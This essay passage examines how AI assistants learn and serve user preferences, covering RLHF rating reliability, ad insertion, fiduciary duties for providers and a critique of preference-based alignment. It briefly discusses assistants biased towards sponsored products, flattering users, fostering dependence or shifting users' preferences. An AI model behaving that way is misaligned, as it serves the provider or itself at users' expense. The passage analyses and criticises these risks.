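Checking whether a question's wording changes the result also matters for AI, starting with the ratings used to train it, before any user is involved. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that these ratings have problems that survey researchers have studied for decades. People give answers without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend repeating questions over time, rewording them and randomising their order. Psychologists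 and economists have applied similar checks to risk questionnaires.

The flipped verdicts show that the results depend on which raters are kept in the data, but they don't show that those raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is a limited test. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent but will be answering a different question from one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

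Rewording can also improve what a system learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed the question so that people's judgments would better match the learning algorithm's assumptions. The algorithm learned more accurate goals under one set of assumptions, but did not improve consistently under another. The response-order trial showed that presentation can also distort people's answers. If an assistant always listed the most expensive hotel first, it might mistake the effect of the order for a family's preference for expensive hotels. Its provider could check for this by randomising the order for a sample of users.

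### Keeping the provider's interest out of the choice

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a way to place advertisements in chatbots' answers so that they fit the conversation and disrupt it less. But it defines the social welfare to be maximised as the benefit to the advertiser plus the benefit to the platform. In its example of a family holiday in New York, that sum leaves out the benefit to the family.

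Aguirre and colleagues proposed "AI loyalty" as an alternative. They say designers should eliminate clear conflicts of interest where they can, disclose the rest prominently, and make the system's goals open to inspection. They doubt that disclosure alone would work, because companies bury it in terms that nobody reads. They would also change how companies earn money. A provider has no reason to distort a recommendation if its revenue depends on people using the assistant, not on what the assistant recommends, as with a subscription or a feature included in the price of a phone.

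Benthall and Shekman turn the fiduciary idea into a procedure. The designer establishes the context, identifies the principals, assesses their interests, combines those interests if there are several principals, and then checks the system for loyalty and care. They favour a duty to serve users' best interests over obedience, because instructions to complex software are always incomplete. An email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time, in case the deletion was a mistake, serves the user better than one that erases them at once.

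More recent work focuses on the company behind the assistant. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should meet a standard like that of lawyers, surgeons and investment managers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company could breach the duty of loyalty by giving an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer takes on fiduciary duties by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites long-term reliance. Under those duties, the developer must eliminate any conflict of interest or, if that isn't possible, keep it from influencing decisions. If neither is possible, the developer must stop the conflicted activity.

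Lange thinks this is harder for AI than for finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a company that trains its model to keep users engaged builds the conflict into the model. The Schwab case complicates the contrast because Schwab built its interest into the portfolio, as cash. Still, anyone with Schwab's analyses could calculate what the cash cost clients. There is no comparable way to remove the effect of engagement training from a model and see how its output would change.

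Subscriptions don't fully solve this. They remove the reason to favour a particular hotel, but a company that earns its money from renewals still gains from an assistant that flatters its users or makes them dependent. Subscriptions may also limit loyal assistants to people who can pay, as Aguirre and colleagues admit.

Companies have made some commitments of their own. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to optimise for engagement at the expense of users' long-term interests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not revenue. These promises concern intentions, which outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI also acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models don't yet fully reflect it.

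Users can also reduce this bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The researchers see a case for policy on those products. But the prompt helps only people who suspect a bias and know to use it, and an assistant that shops without supervision may never show the family a comparison.

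The best-known objections to fiduciary duties for technology companies come from the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen. According to Lange, they point to companies whose business models conflict with users' interests, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label will displace stronger measures. Lange replies by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and presenting it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. Benthall and Shekman add that company directors must already obey the law while serving shareholders, so a duty to users would be one more legal constraint.

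A fiduciary duty didn't stop Schwab from profiting from its robo-adviser clients' cash, but it gave the SEC grounds to act and recover money for them. The same duty led to no US penalties for misjudging clients' risk tolerance. If AI assistants followed the same pattern, a fiduciary duty would do more to punish conflicts of interest than to make companies understand their users.

### Whether preferences are the right target

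These practices could all help an assistant work out what a family prefers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal for a general assistant. A system that matches preferences needs them to be stable, complete and comparable. The researchers think people's preferences often have none of these properties, because people construct them from deeper values and reasons.

They accept the approach for narrow tasks such as buying groceries and planning travel, where people can usually say how they trade quality against cost. The objection therefore doesn't apply to much of what the family's assistant does. Choosing a portfolio is arguably another such task, since finance theory needs only a trade-off between return and risk.

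The objection matters when the assistant's role grows. Suppose the parents ask whether to move nearer to an ailing grandmother or stay close to the children's school. They may have no ranking of the two, so a score presented as their preference would mislead them. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant would help the parents understand what each choice involved and leave the decision to them, without pretending to know which was better.

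One reply is that the assistant could aim to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what the parents would want if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It handles mistakes but not real changes in values. If a parent takes a demanding job and gradually comes to care less about evenings at home, neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. An assistant that served only the current preference might also have an incentive to shift it towards something easier to satisfy. Aguirre and colleagues' proposal has the same problem, since they want loyal assistants to learn values from revealed preferences where possible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related criticism that RLHF fixes people's preferences as they were when the raters gave their answers.

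Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with the standards appropriate to its role. Suitability fits this proposal because it is a standard for the role of adviser, and the client's preferences are only one input to it, alongside facts such as what losses the client can afford. This connection is an inference from the rules and is not part of their argument.

Moving from preferences to standards requires someone to write the standards. In finance, legislators, regulators and courts wrote them over decades. For general assistants, the most detailed standards so far are documents that companies wrote for their own models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the outcome to negotiate the standards, which would be slow and contentious, as the EU's attempt to reform its suitability rules shows. They also accept that an assistant with good standards would still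 have to learn each user's preferences. The family's assistant, for example, would still need to find out whether the family can afford to lose $3,000.
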